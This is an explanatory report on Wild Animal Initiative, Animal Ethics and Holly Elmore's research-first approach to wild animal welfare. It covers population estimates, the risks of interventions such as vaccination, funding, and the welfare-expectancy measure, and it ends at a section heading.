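# Wild Animal Initiative, Animal Ethics and the research-first approach to wild animal welfare

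## What are Wild Animal Initiative and Animal Ethics, and where did they come from?

Wild Animal Initiative and Animal Ethics are two American nonprofits that work on the suffering of animals living outside direct human control. Both hold that this suffering matters morally whether people or nature caused it, and that humans know too little to relieve much of it today. They therefore promote research, particularly a new academic field that would study the welfare of individual wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative, which dates from 2019, focuses on building that field among scientists. Animal Ethics, which dates from 2013, also tries to change how the public thinks about animals. The evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore also worked on the problem, studying practical measures for the think tank Rethink Priorities and later co-writing a survey of the whole movement.

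### Numbers and early deaths

The case for caring about wild animals depends heavily on how many there are. In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Wild Animal Initiative's executive director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, estimated that there are roughly 88 billion wild mammals, 200 billion birds, a trillion reptiles, a trillion amphibians and 10 trillion fish. He put the number of land arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, at roughly 100,000 trillion. He suggested that if each living human were a dot and all those dots fitted on a coin, the dots for land arthropods would need a football pitch.

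He also warned that the estimates become less certain as the populations get larger. For example, *Why Wild Animals?*, by the charity evaluator Animal Charity Evaluators, puts the total number of wild animals at about 1,000 trillion, a hundredth of Meyer Shorb's figure for land arthropods alone. Wild animals far outnumber farmed animals on either estimate. Animal Charity Evaluators counts about 112 billion farmed animals, including fish, and Meyer Shorb's figure for wild vertebrates is roughly a hundred times that, even without counting insects. Whether insects can feel is unsettled, but Meyer Shorb argues that even if a 10% chance of sentience shrinks the football pitch to a tenth of its size, it is still far bigger than the coin.

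Most of these animals die young because their parents produce far more offspring than are needed to replace them. In a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed. Many frogs lay hundreds or thousands of eggs a year. If a pair produces 2,000 eggs over a lifetime, about 1,998 of the offspring must die before they reproduce. Oscar Horta, a philosopher and co-founder of Animal Ethics, said in his 2018 effective altruism conference talk *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering* that many never find food, others freeze, and predators eat others alive. Some poison dart frogs, however, lay only three to six eggs, carry the tadpoles up a tree on their backs and return every day to feed them.

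How much suffering these deaths cause is harder to estimate. Animal Ethics' book-length guide *Introduction to wild animal suffering* (2020) argues that many young animals experience little more than the pain of their deaths, so suffering probably outweighs happiness for most animals that come into existence. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik adds that even the adults of small species live for a few years at most, and often for weeks, which leaves little time for good experiences to make up for a painful death.

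The inference from early deaths to bad lives depends on when in development an animal begins to feel, how long dying takes and how much it hurts, and mortality tables don't measure any of these. Animal Ethics grants that some of the young may never become sentient, and an embryo that dies before it can feel has not suffered. Meyer Shorb calls himself "wildly uncertain" about what wild lives are like. It is well established that huge numbers of animals die early, but the claim that most of them have net-negative lives, meaning lives with more bad experience than good, is a hypothesis, and testing it is a large part of the new field's purpose.

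### Individuals, not species

Wild animal welfare means how good or bad the lives of individual wild animals are for those animals. Wild Animal Initiative counts only mental experience as welfare, while some other definitions include physical health or the freedom to behave naturally. In *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (2025), a review of the movement for conservationists, the philosophers Ronald Sandler and Clare Palmer point out that males of many species naturally fight over mates and sometimes die of it, so natural behaviour is a poor measure of how well an animal is doing.

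"Wild animal suffering" can mean suffering from any cause, but many writers reserve the term for harms that are at least partly natural, because other animal advocates leave those out. Animal Ethics distinguishes harms that people inflict directly, such as hunting, from harms that follow indirectly from human activity, such as entanglement in lost fishing nets, and from natural harms, such as starvation and disease.

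Conservationists aim to protect species, populations and ecosystems rather than individual animals, and they accept some harm to individuals along the way. Sandler and Palmer mention the killing of grey squirrels in Britain, cats and foxes in Australia, and rats, stoats and possums in New Zealand, sometimes by methods likely to cause considerable suffering. Advocates of compassionate conservation object to such methods, but they ask only that conservationists avoid doing harm, whereas people in the wild animal welfare movement aim, at least in the long run, to relieve the hunger or disease that animals would suffer anyway. Horta said in his talk that someone who cares about animals themselves is not really concerned with what happens to the species as such.

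The idea of a science of wild animal welfare is older than either organisation. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed it in "Towards welfare biology", a 1995 article in *Biology and Philosophy*. Horta uses the term "welfare biology" to mean the study of living beings with respect to their positive and negative wellbeing. In 2018 he complained that nobody in the life sciences was doing it. Animal welfare scientists studied farmed and captive animals, or wild ones that people hunted and fished. Ecologists studied wild populations in great detail but did not ask how the individual animals felt. A significant part of the literature he could list came from people in philosophy, ethics and related fields rather than biologists.

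Wild Animal Initiative now prefers to call its field wild animal welfare science. *The emerging field of wild animal welfare science* (2026), by Vittoria Elliott, Mal Graham and their co-authors, introduced it to ecologists as an interdisciplinary field that extends the study of welfare to wild animals, useful both for improving their lives and for understanding their emotional states. The paper is written for working scientists, and its abstract does not describe nature as a moral catastrophe. Its tone is a good guide to how the organisation now presents itself.

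### A merger and a change of course

Wild Animal Initiative came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. Two small groups in the movement, Wild-Animal Suffering Research and Utility Farm, had already taken up wild animals. According to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Animals in the wild often suffer a great deal*, Persis Eskander led Wild-Animal Suffering Research and later became a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Abraham Rowe, who had also run corporate campaigns for the charity Mercy For Animals, helped found Utility Farm.

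Sources disagree on when Wild-Animal Suffering Research and Utility Farm started. One account describes Wild-Animal Suffering Research as a 2016 project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, but Eskander's introduction of the project dates from July 2017. Wikipedia's article *Wild Animal Initiative* dates Utility Farm to 2016, while other accounts date it to 2017.

The two groups announced their merger on 21 January 2019. In the announcement (Wild Animal Initiative, 2019), they said that their work overlapped, their values matched, and one organisation could coordinate research and academic outreach better than two. They aimed to understand the problem, develop solutions and build an academic community. The one near-term solution they named was promoting humane insecticides. Farmers already kill insects in enormous numbers, so switching to a product that kills less painfully could in principle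 reduce suffering without anyone having to redesign an ecosystem.

By that July the staff had compiled a database of 255 common insecticides. Wild Animal Initiative's *Six-month progress update* (2019) reports that they were studying how each one kills and trying to judge how painful it was, or at least to identify where the evidence ran out. Even this modest proposal depends on basic science, because ranking the products requires knowing whether insects feel pain and what kinds of poisoning would hurt them.

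The emphasis had already begun to shift by April 2019, when Rowe resigned as executive director, three months after the merger, and asked for a successor better placed to lead academic work. In *Wild Animal Initiative is hiring an Executive Director*, Rowe (2019) wrote that building academic communities would be "critical to the long term success of this work", that the organisation might have held itself back by not starting the search sooner, and that the task looked more monumental the more the staff learned about wild animals' lives. The board chose Mal Graham, whose doctorate in engineering mechanics was on how snakes jump and glide.

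By its July update, the organisation already seemed different. The staff had submitted or sponsored two papers for journals, one of which modelled how death rates at different ages affect welfare, and were helping a young researcher look for funding to open a first welfare biology laboratory. They estimated that they accounted for about half of the hours spent on these issues worldwide. They were also trying to raise $50,000 over the summer, which suggests how small the field was at the time.

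### Animal Ethics

Leah McKelvie, Daniel Dorado and Oscar Horta founded Animal Ethics in 2013. Horta, a professor of philosophy at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, had argued in a 2010 paper that people have a duty to intervene in nature to help suffering animals. The paper, which Faunalytics summarises in *Should Humans Intervene in Nature to Stop Wild Animal Suffering?*, begins by disputing the common belief that wild animals live relatively easy and happy lives.

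The organisation mainly tries to change people's attitudes. Its staff argue against speciesism, the practice of giving an animal's interests less weight because of its species, and they want people to care about suffering whatever caused it. They publish a website in 11 languages and a 28-part video course on wild animal suffering, offer university courses and train secondary school teachers to discuss speciesism in class. Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare*, written by Elmore and her colleague William McAuliffe in 2024, describes this work as a long-term bet that a change in attitudes, once widespread, will not easily reverse, and will produce supporters for large-scale interventions (deliberate changes meant to help whole wild populations) if these ever become possible. The organisation favours young audiences because their views are less settled and they will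 have influence for longer.

Animal Ethics does some of the same work as Wild Animal Initiative. By 2018 its staff had interviewed about 15 scientists, mostly biologists, in Europe and the Americas about which research projects might appeal to their colleagues. They had also begun drafting projects and course outlines that biologists could use. In a strategy article, Animal Ethics treats gaining knowledge and changing attitudes as parts of one plan.

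The two organisations differ mostly in what they ask of their audience. Animal Ethics' guide presents seven chapters of moral philosophy before the part on academic research. A biologist who applies to Wild Animal Initiative for a grant has to take the animal's point of view seriously as a scientific matter, but doesn't have to accept any argument about duties to intervene. Elmore and McAuliffe suggest that Wild Animal Initiative's strict selection of grant applications helps protect the field against the charge that activism has compromised it. Animal Ethics doesn't have that kind of reputation to protect, and it says openly what it wants the knowledge for.

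### Holly Elmore's work

Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she was also president of the effective altruism group. At Rethink Priorities, she looked for something people could do soon to help wild animals, and chose to focus on rats and mice. In the interview *Holly Elmore on reducing rodent suffering*, she also discussed harder questions, including the ethics of killing carnivores and how anyone could tell, with present knowledge, whether an intervention does more good than harm.

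Rodents looked like a promising place to start because people already poison them on a vast scale. Rethink Priorities' *The rodent birth control landscape*, published in April 2022, largely describes what the poisons do. The most common poisons, anticoagulants, stop blood from clotting, so ordinary wear on blood vessels causes internal bleeding. Death usually takes five to seven days. The delay helps the people who lay the bait, because rodents avoid a food once they have seen others get sick from it. In one study the report cites, a third of rats that ate the anticoagulant brodifacoum became paralysed two days before they died. The poisons also travel up the food chain. Another study found anticoagulants in the livers of 82% of dead eagles recovered across the United States.

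Elmore's preferred alternative was ContraPest, a liquid bait approved by the US Environmental Protection Agency that lowers rats' fertility without killing them. Because birth control takes months to shrink a population, she proposed pairing it with quicker ways of killing, such as snap traps, instead of poison.

The recommendation did not last. Elmore's second report, *Eradicating rodenticides from U.S. pest management is less practical than we thought*, examined why pest controllers use poison. State and federal laws protect the use of poisons in farming. Food processors and conservationists might use less if they had a good substitute, such as a solid birth control bait, but none was available. In the third report, *Paths to reducing rodenticide use in the U.S.*, the team concluded that ContraPest was too expensive and cumbersome to replace poison. They were also pessimistic about bans,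 because California's restriction on the strongest anticoagulants was full of exemptions and might push users towards even crueller products. Their first choice became investment in research on better rodent birth control.

The team deserves credit for publishing the reversal, which matters somewhat to the argument as a whole. A year of further inquiry overturned the main recommendation even though rat control is about as favourable a case as the movement could have, with a familiar animal, an obvious harm and a product already on sale.

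Elmore also supervised and edited McKay (2021), *Monitoring wild animal welfare via vocalizations*, a report on measuring welfare from a distance. Hannah McKay proposed placing microphones in wild habitats and using machine learning to infer emotional states from the recordings. Emotion changes an animal's breathing and the tension of its vocal tract, which changes its calls. Rats, for instance, give warning calls at around 22 kilohertz and social calls at around 50, both above the range of human hearing. The recorders are cheap, at about $1,050 each.

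The main obstacle is biological. Researchers can tell fairly well how aroused a mammal is from its call, because aroused animals call louder and faster, but they have much more trouble telling whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, which is what matters for welfare. McKay reports that Elmore thought the field's most important priority was recruiting mainstream academics. A listening network appealed partly because it gathers information without proposing to change anything, so newcomers have little to object to.

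The landscape analysis came out in 2024, when Elmore was already campaigning for a pause in AI development. She and McAuliffe interviewed the leaders of five organisations and let them correct the drafts, so the profiles are close to how the organisations describe themselves.

| Organisation | Main work | Approximate yearly spending or budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Grants, research and support for scientists | $2.3 million (2023) |
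| Animal Charity Evaluators | Rating animal charities and making grants | $1.8 million |
| Welfare Footprint | Estimating how long animals spend in pain, and how severe it is | $400,000 |
| Animal Ethics | Changing attitudes, academic outreach | $200,000, in some years under $100,000 |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare program | Research and events across the sciences and humanities | $200,000 |

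The total is at most $4.9 million a year, and several of the five spend much of their money on other animals. Donors gave about $200 million to farmed animal welfare in 2020.

Elmore and McAuliffe reason that helping wild animals at scale requires three things: valid ways to measure welfare, the technical ability to act, and the consent of those who could block or carry out a measure. They found four gaps in meeting these requirements. Academic outreach paid little attention to the most numerous animals, since most of the money had gone to mammals and birds. (Horta had expected this in 2018 and defended it as a first step.) Few people were addressing anyone outside universities, and none of the five lobbied or litigated. Hardly anyone was developing the technology. And almost nobody was helping animals directly, apart from some small grants by Animal Charity Evaluators, such as $10,000 towards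 a rule requiring bird-safe glass in Washington, D.C. The next section covers the reasons for this restraint.

All five organisations relied on academic outreach to some degree. Elmore and McAuliffe offer three possible explanations for the agreement: the evidence may support it, the leaders may have picked up one another's biases, or they may have similar professional backgrounds and skills. Shared bias is hard to rule out in a community this small. In 2020, Wild Animal Initiative was holding monthly calls with the leaders of Animal Ethics and Rethink Priorities, according to its programme report for Animal Charity Evaluators, *Wild Animal Initiative reporting of programs* (2020). Rethink Priorities has since worked on one of the gaps through *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals*, an attempt to identify measures that are usable now or close to it.

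### Who pays

This work has depended on very few donors. Both of Wild Animal Initiative's predecessors relied partly on grants from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations from people in the movement. Much larger funding came in June 2021, when Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded Wild Animal Initiative $3.5 million. The funder later supplied more than half of the organisation's budget, then stopped funding wild animal welfare.

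Wild Animal Initiative budgeted about $3.8 million for 2025 and set a target of $4.1 million for 2026, and late in 2025 it was still $267,000 short of that target. That year it received its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism, and it planned to hire a fundraiser to find more. With another $3.1 million, it would fund university research hubs and start work on a prize competition for better rodent contraception, which Elmore's team had recommended.

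Five wild animal welfare groups, including Wild Animal Initiative and Animal Ethics, estimate that they could spend an extra $3.16 million to $8.23 million well in 2027 (Katz and colleagues, 2026, *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding*). Rethink Priorities, which organised the exercise, checked only that the groups had used a consistent method. Wild Animal Initiative receives most of the money that goes to the five and reported the most room for more. Katz and colleagues discuss a separate fund for wild animals, partly because a general animal welfare funder can change its strategy in any year and leave the whole movement short of money.

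## Why do they put research before large interventions?

Wild Animal Initiative and Animal Ethics both hope that people will one day help wild animals on a large scale, but they put research first because the effects of large interventions are still too uncertain. Researchers can barely measure how well wild animals are doing. Most changes to one species also affect other species, so an intervention that helps some animals will often harm others, and nobody can yet reliably weigh the gains against the losses. A large intervention might therefore make animals suffer more, and the people behind it might never find out.

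### How a vaccine could do harm

Vaccinating wild animals seems clearly kind, but it could increase or reduce suffering depending on how the animals die instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the food supply limits the size of a population and that a disease kills 30 of the animals each year. A vaccination campaign wipes out the disease, but there is no more food than before, so 30 more animals starve each year. If each death from the disease causes 5 units of suffering and each death from starvation causes 8, the yearly total rises from 150 to 240. If each death from starvation causes only 3, the total falls to 90.

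The vaccine works equally well in both cases. The result depends on how bad the two deaths are, which nobody can learn by counting deaths. Knowing which death is worse isn't always enough either, because the result can depend on how much worse it is. Suppose the habitat can support a few of the survivors, so that only 20 more animals starve. At 8 units each, their deaths add up to 160, slightly more than the disease caused, so the campaign does harm. At 7 units each, they add up to 140, slightly less than the disease caused, so the campaign does good even though starvation is still the worse death.

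Vaccinated animals also live longer before they starve, and the sums don't account for whether that extra time is pleasant or miserable. A full account would also include the campaign's indirect effects on animals other than those it aims to help.

Meyer Shorb discussed with 80,000 Hours how Finland vaccinated foxes and raccoon dogs against rabies by scattering bait that contained an oral vaccine. He is fairly sure that most other deaths are much less painful than rabies, so he would accept the animals dying of other causes instead. He worries more that vaccination might increase the number of foxes, which would then eat more rodents. Whether a smaller rodent population would be a loss depends partly on whether rodents' lives are good on balance, which nobody knows. He saw no sign of disaster in Finland, but he would have liked the government to monitor the ecological effects more closely.

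Animal Ethics' *Strategic considerations for effective wild animal suffering work* proposes combining vaccination with contraception. If fewer animals are born, those that survive the disease could avoid starvation. Meyer Shorb describes the ideal result as a population of the same size with fewer births, fewer early deaths and more healthy adults. Achieving this would require giving the right dose to the right number of animals. Many species share the hormones that control reproduction, so contraceptive bait meant for one may affect another. Some contraceptives may also make animals more irritable or less sociable.

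### Effects on other species

Chains of indirect effects can be long. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Meyer Shorb traced one that began when hunters wiped out wolves in parts of the American Midwest and Northeast. Leash laws later reduced the number of loose dogs, and coyotes moved in from the Great Plains. The coyotes made life harder for red foxes, which rely more on rodents for food than coyotes do. Rodents, which host the ticks that carry Lyme disease, then became more common, an effect that people who voted for leash laws presumably hadn't considered.

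Shorter chains can be surprising too. Animal Ethics suggests protecting certain large herbivores because they eat plants that would otherwise feed huge numbers of small, short-lived animals. Guldemond and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of savanna elephants and found that more elephants meant fewer trees and herbs, but they found no significant effect on the abundance of other vertebrates or of invertebrates. The studies may have been too weak to detect an effect, but the fact that elephants eat a lot of plants isn't enough to support the suggestion.

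Meyer Shorb thinks the public exaggerates how fragile ecosystems are. He compares them to a real spider's web, in which some strands hold up the whole structure and the spider can replace many of the others. But a change that doesn't cause an ecosystem to collapse may still make its animals worse off. If one rodent species disappears and another takes its place, the forest may function much as before, while the new rodents suffer from a much worse parasite.

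One way to avoid the problem is to choose measures that don't change animal numbers. Humane insecticides, which Wild Animal Initiative promoted at first, had this advantage. But the approach works best where people already control how animals die, as in pest control, and most wild animals die of hunger, disease or predation without human involvement.

### Three preconditions

The think tank Rethink Priorities presents valid measurement, technical ability and stakeholder buy-in as necessary for helping wild animals at scale. It leaves open whether meeting all three conditions would be enough.

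Valid measurement means knowing how well an animal is faring and what makes it fare better or worse. A ranking is enough to say that a fox is better off in one wood than in another, but to say that a vaccination campaign did more good than harm, researchers need to know the sizes of the gains and losses, on a scale that covers both foxes and voles. It is still unclear whether gains and losses in welfare have sizes of that kind. Few scientists have worked on the problem. When Michael Beaulieu (2023) sampled eight journals for Wild Animal Initiative, only 6% of the animal welfare studies examined wild animals, and only 1% of the conservation studies mentioned a term related to welfare.

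Technical ability means having tools that work well, reach large populations, spare other species and let people reverse mistakes. These aims can conflict. A vet who injects a vaccine knows which animal received it, but can't catch every fox in a forest. Vaccine bait reaches many more foxes, but some oral vaccines give weaker protection, and other animals may eat the bait.

Stakeholder buy-in includes active help and permission. Scientists have to choose this subject over others, and funders have to pay them. Governments have to allow the measure, and public opposition could persuade them not to. Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2023) asked British adults which kinds of help they would support. The most popular were rescuing trapped and injured animals and helping animals in fires and natural disasters. Genetic modification was the least popular, and fertility control also had low support.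 This is awkward for the advocates, since contraception might stop a vaccination campaign from ending in starvation.

The preconditions also affect one another. A policymaker who wants evidence before supporting a policy may be impossible to persuade until measurement improves. This is one argument for starting with science, though it doesn't mean everyone in the movement should be a scientist.

### Which questions come first?

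Animal Ethics gives priority to questions about how to develop the field: which research and actions would most influence later progress, which kinds of help the public and policymakers would support, and which topics would attract scientists. The argument from uncertainty seems to point instead to the deepest questions, such as how much good and bad experience a population contains. Animal Ethics calls these foundational questions and thinks most effort should go elsewhere for now, because a study that leads other researchers to do ten more may be worth more than a study of a deeper question that nobody follows up.

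Animal Ethics looked for suitable topics through two studies of scholars and students in biology, veterinary science and related fields. Three appealed to both groups: vaccinating wild animals, helping animals in extreme weather, and helping animals in cities. Each gives researchers a practical reason to study indirect effects. Cities are also easier to monitor than wilderness. Animal Ethics would apply the lessons from cities to farmland, and then to the wild.

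Some of the early research wouldn't require fieldwork. Animal Ethics suggests that researchers reexamine what ecologists have published on hunger, disease, weather and death rates from the animals' point of view. Urban ecologists, for instance, have studied many species because people find them a nuisance, and the same findings could help people improve the animals' lives.

Concrete cases also make the idea easier to accept. Animal Ethics reports that people resist the abstract proposal to reduce wild animal suffering more than most examples of it. Many already approve of rescuing animals from floods or building shelters against the cold. Weather is a particularly good subject because climate change has blurred the line between natural and human-caused harm, so even people who feel responsible only for the harm humans do may agree to help. Meyer Shorb likes controlled burning for a similar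 reason. Small, slow fires reduce the risk of huge ones, which protects people's homes and gives voles, snakes and grasshoppers a better chance of escape.

Animal Ethics chooses its messages in the same way. It advises advocates to say what is likely to work on today's audiences, rather than what would work on unbiased, well-informed people. It recommends using specific examples, stressing that help is possible, and generally avoiding controversial ways of helping larger numbers of animals, such as engineering whole ecosystems. Bolder messages might become suitable as awareness grows.

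The strategy is sensible for a small movement, but it has two drawbacks. Popular topics may not be the ones that matter most to the most animals. Foxes, for example, are easier to vaccinate and to care about than insects. The advice on messages could also damage trust. A scientist who joins a project on urban birds might feel misled after learning that some of its supporters hope to redesign ecosystems. Animal Ethics publishes its strategy openly, but an advocate who follows the advice may still leave out something the listener would want to know.

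### Is wild animal suffering intractable?

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), the philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. But they argue that, because of the nature of ecosystems, people have no reason to predict that large-scale interventions would reduce suffering rather than make it worse. They develop this argument through two gene-editing proposals and also discuss the possible moral costs.

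This is close to Wild Animal Initiative's own reason for holding back from large interventions, and it is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Having no reason to expect an improvement is different from having a reason to expect harm, and people can sometimes learn what they don't know. Delon and Purves end by calling for models that predict how interventions would affect biodiversity, ecosystem function and animals' wellbeing. Supporters of wild animal welfare science could happily join the research needed to build these models, but people still disagree about whether the models will ever be good enough.

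Pessimists can point to the cane toads that people brought to Australia to eat agricultural pests, which became pests themselves. They can also point to DDT, an insecticide that farmers sprayed, which built up in fish and then in the birds of prey that ate them. Meyer Shorb replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the people responsible were mostly not trying to predict the effects on wild animals. Scientists have also learned from the results. Few people understood how a chemical could accumulate along a food chain before Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, and now researchers know to check for it.

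The DDT case also partly supports the pessimists. Scientists understood the danger only after farmers had used the chemical widely, and the next intervention could fail in a way nobody has thought of. Meyer Shorb would therefore begin with small trials, watch animal numbers and causes of death, and stop if the results were bad. He prefers measures whose effects wear off. If a contraceptive causes trouble, people can stop putting it out and the effects will fade over some months, but they can't easily remove toads they have released. He admits that stopping a trial doesn't undo the harm it has already done.

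The philosopher Catia Faria also rejects the claim that the problem is intractable. In *Tractability* (2023), a chapter of *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, Faria argues that whether a measure is feasible depends partly on whether people try to make it so. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats present ignorance as permanent, but it doesn't show that trying will succeed. The evidence so far can't settle whether it will, because hardly anyone has tried to build the models that Delon and Purves ask for.

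### Should factory farming come first?

Some animal advocates think the movement should focus on ending factory farming before it turns to wild animals. Factory farming causes enormous suffering, people created it, and advocates already know some ways to reduce it.

Meyer Shorb partly agrees. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that stopping a harm that people are actively causing is often easier than relieving a natural one, and that this is a real argument about cost-effectiveness. He rejects the idea that responsibility should decide which harms to address first, because who caused the pain makes no difference to the animal. He also thinks that ending factory farming is probably necessary for society ever to take wild animals seriously. He finds it hard to imagine people spending heavily on wild animal welfare while they tolerate the torture of farmed animals.

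Meyer Shorb's main reply is that the two problems can't be dealt with one after the other. Raising animals for meat is an inefficient way to produce food, so farmers use huge areas of land to grow feed. If people stopped eating meat, much of that land would become available for other uses, such as forest, grassland or different crops. The choice would determine how many wild animals lived there, of which species, and how well they lived. He calls this a "hinge moment" for land management. If advocates waited until factory farming had ended, other people might already have made that choice, perhaps badly.

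The reply shows that someone should study wild animal welfare before the land changes use. It gives little indication of how soon that will be or how much money the study deserves, and Meyer Shorb says he doesn't know the right division of resources. But the conflict is less serious than it sounds, because wild animal welfare work uses so little money by comparison. Donors gave farmed animal welfare about 40 times as much in 2020 as the five organisations in Elmore and McAuliffe's analysis spend in a year. Doubling those organisations' spending would take about 2.5% of the farmed animal donations. An advocate could give factory farming a much higher priority than wild animals and still think that the research deserves more money than it gets.

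### Acting before the answers are in

The research-first approach draws criticism from people who want to act sooner. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that if people have a duty to reduce wild animal suffering, research aimed only at interventions in the distant future is not enough, because huge numbers of animals are suffering now. It also argues that some measures may be justified despite incomplete knowledge.

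Meyer Shorb told 80,000 Hours that it can be reasonable to try a measure whose overall effect is uncertain, because scientists learn what goes wrong and policymakers get something to support. He compares this to reducing human poverty. Richer people may buy more factory-farmed meat, but he would still help them out of poverty and work on factory farming too. He warns that he may be reasoning towards the answer he wants. He limits the argument to measures that provide lessons useful elsewhere or use tools that could be used long into the future. For a one-off improvement, such as ships that stun fish with electricity, he would want more confidence that the benefits outweigh the harm.

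The 2026 paper, summarised in Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, offers a more formal way to decide. The decision-maker starts with the expected benefit to animals, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and then makes two adjustments for ecological risk.

The first adjustment reduces the expected benefit if the measure would seriously disturb an ecosystem. Major disturbances tend to favour animals that breed quickly, mature early and die young. If these animals have harsh lives, a measure could increase suffering by allowing many more of them to exist, even if it helps the animals it is meant to help.

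The second gives extra weight to damage that people can't easily repair, such as an extinction, salty soil or the collapse of a food web. Later generations may know how to create ecosystems in which animals live better, and they will need species and habitats to do it. So a consequentialist who doesn't value species for their own sake still has a reason to avoid losing them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ambitious measure has an expected benefit of 100 units, a penalty of 50 for disturbance and a penalty of 60 for possible irreversible damage. Its score is minus 10. A modest measure with an expected benefit of 40 and penalties of 5 and 5 scores 30. Under the rule, the modest measure ranks higher, even though its expected benefit is less than half as large.

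The paper recommends starting where suffering is severe and the ecological risk is small. One option is to vaccinate animals against long, painful diseases such as mange, or chronic wasting disease in deer. Vaccinating against the worst diseases is more likely to reduce suffering, because whatever kills the animals instead is more likely to be milder. Another option is to eliminate parasites whose ecological role other species could fill. Warble flies, whose larvae burrow under their hosts' skin, are a candidate. Cities and farmland are also suitable places to start, because their simpler ecosystems make results easier to predict. Riskier trials could take place on islands or in fenced reserves, where mistakes are less likely to spread.

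The rule is a reasonable guide to caution, but it can't yet produce a precise answer. Anyone using it has to estimate how much animals of different species suffer, how an ecosystem will respond and what a lost species might be worth in the future. As Faunalytics notes, the paper doesn't supply the data or field methods needed to carry out such measures safely. Before vaccinating deer, someone would still have to find out how bad the disease is and what the deer would die of instead.

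## What has the research produced, and is it worth the money?

So far the research has produced some useful concepts, a few ways to measure welfare and a growing community of scientists, but no large-scale intervention ready to use. Wild Animal Initiative divides the work into three parts: finding out what makes wild animals' lives better or worse, building tools to measure welfare across many animals, and exploring possible interventions. The tools matter most at this stage because without them nobody can tell how much a parasite bothers a mouse, or whether removing it helped.

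Wild Animal Initiative does some research itself and pays university scientists to do more. Between 2023 and late 2025 it awarded $4.7 million to 72 projects, an average of about $65,000 each, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 review, *Wild Animal Initiative*.

### Adding up a life

Most wild animals never reach adulthood, so a study of healthy adults could give a badly misleading picture of how a species fares. Luke Hecht of Wild Animal Initiative proposed a way around this in "The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare", a 2021 paper in *Biological Reviews* that Animal Charity Evaluators (2021) listed among the references for its review that year. He called the measure welfare expectancy. It resembles life expectancy, except that it adds up welfare instead of years:

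W = Σ l(x) × w(x)

Here l(x) is the share of newborn animals that survive to age x, and w(x) is the average welfare of the animals alive at that age. Multiplying the two for each age and adding the results gives a newborn's expected lifetime welfare.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 animals hatch and each has a first week worth -0.9. At the end of that week, 990 die. The other 10 live for 100 more weeks, each worth +1. The first week contributes -0.9 to the value of the average life. Each later week contributes 0.01, because only 1% of the animals are still alive, so the 100 later weeks contribute 1 in total. The average life is therefore worth +0.1. If the first week is worth -1.1 instead, the average life is worth -0.1.

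In this example, a small difference in the first week, which scientists know least about, determines whether the average life is good or bad. The example also shows why helping the young could matter so much. The hatchlings live 1,000 weeks in total before the deaths, and the survivors live another 1,000 afterwards, so making every hatchling's first week better by 0.1 would do as much good as making every week of adult life better by 0.1.

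However, the average doesn't show how welfare is distributed among the animals. In both versions, 990 of the 1,000 animals have net-negative lives. Anyone who judges a population by its welfare expectancy is making the ethical assumption that ten long, good lives can make up for 990 short, bad ones.

Ecologists have survival figures for many species, but hardly anyone has figures for welfare at each age. The sum also requires a scale with a real zero, so that -0.9 means the week was bad on balance, not just worse than later weeks.

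### What can scientists measure?

A welfare indicator is something measurable, such as a behaviour or a substance in the blood, that tracks how well an animal is faring. To validate one, researchers expose animals to conditions that should feel good or bad and check whether the indicator changes. Animal Charity Evaluators credits Wild Animal Initiative's own staff with validating two indicators by 2025 and nearly finishing a third.

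This work included a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of oxidative status, the balance between reactive molecules that damage cells and the antioxidants that neutralise them. A test for it could in principle work on many species. But the balance can also change for reasons, such as hard exercise or breeding, that may have little to do with how an animal feels.

Another project tests possible welfare indicators for house sparrows that researchers can record without disturbing the birds. Animal Charity Evaluators also counts welfare expectancy as a metric, which is generous because it is a way to combine measurements that researchers still have to make. The evaluators acknowledge that the staff's main successes have been concepts and reviews, with few tools ready for use in the field.

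One project the organisation funds comes closer to an intervention. Intestinal worms can live in wild mice without killing them. The researchers deworm some of the mice, expecting them to fare better, and examine whether the effect depends on diet. If it works, they will have learned something about how much parasites matter and tested a treatment on a small scale.

To validate an indicator, researchers usually need some animals to be worse off than others, but Wild Animal Initiative tells applicants on its *Grants* page that it is less likely to choose a project that would harm animals. Another advantage of the design is that deworming creates this difference by making some of the mice better off.

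All validation of this kind involves some circularity. To test an indicator of how a mouse feels, researchers have to assume that deworming makes the mouse feel better. A change in the indicator shows that it responds to deworming, but only that assumption links the response to how the mouse feels. The assumption seems safe for mice, but a similar one would be much less safe for insects, because scientists disagree about whether insects feel anything. The best remedy is probably to test several indicators under several conditions and see whether they agree.

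Some other grantees are trying to make measurement easier. One team developed a judgement bias test for young wild fish. Such tests rely on the finding that animals in a bad state tend to treat an ambiguous signal as bad news. A newer project combines a similar approach with machine learning to test more fish. Another team hopes to measure the stress hormone cortisol in wild mammals' hair from a distance, by analysing how the hair scatters light. A third team will instead study how bush rats react to controlled burns and write guidelines for the people who set them.

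Most of the funded projects have not published results. A team may need months to recruit a doctoral student or obtain permits, and then has to wait for the right field season. Analysis and journal review then take more time. Most of the published results come from the earliest rounds, when the organisation funded the widest variety of topics.

### From scattered projects to research programmes

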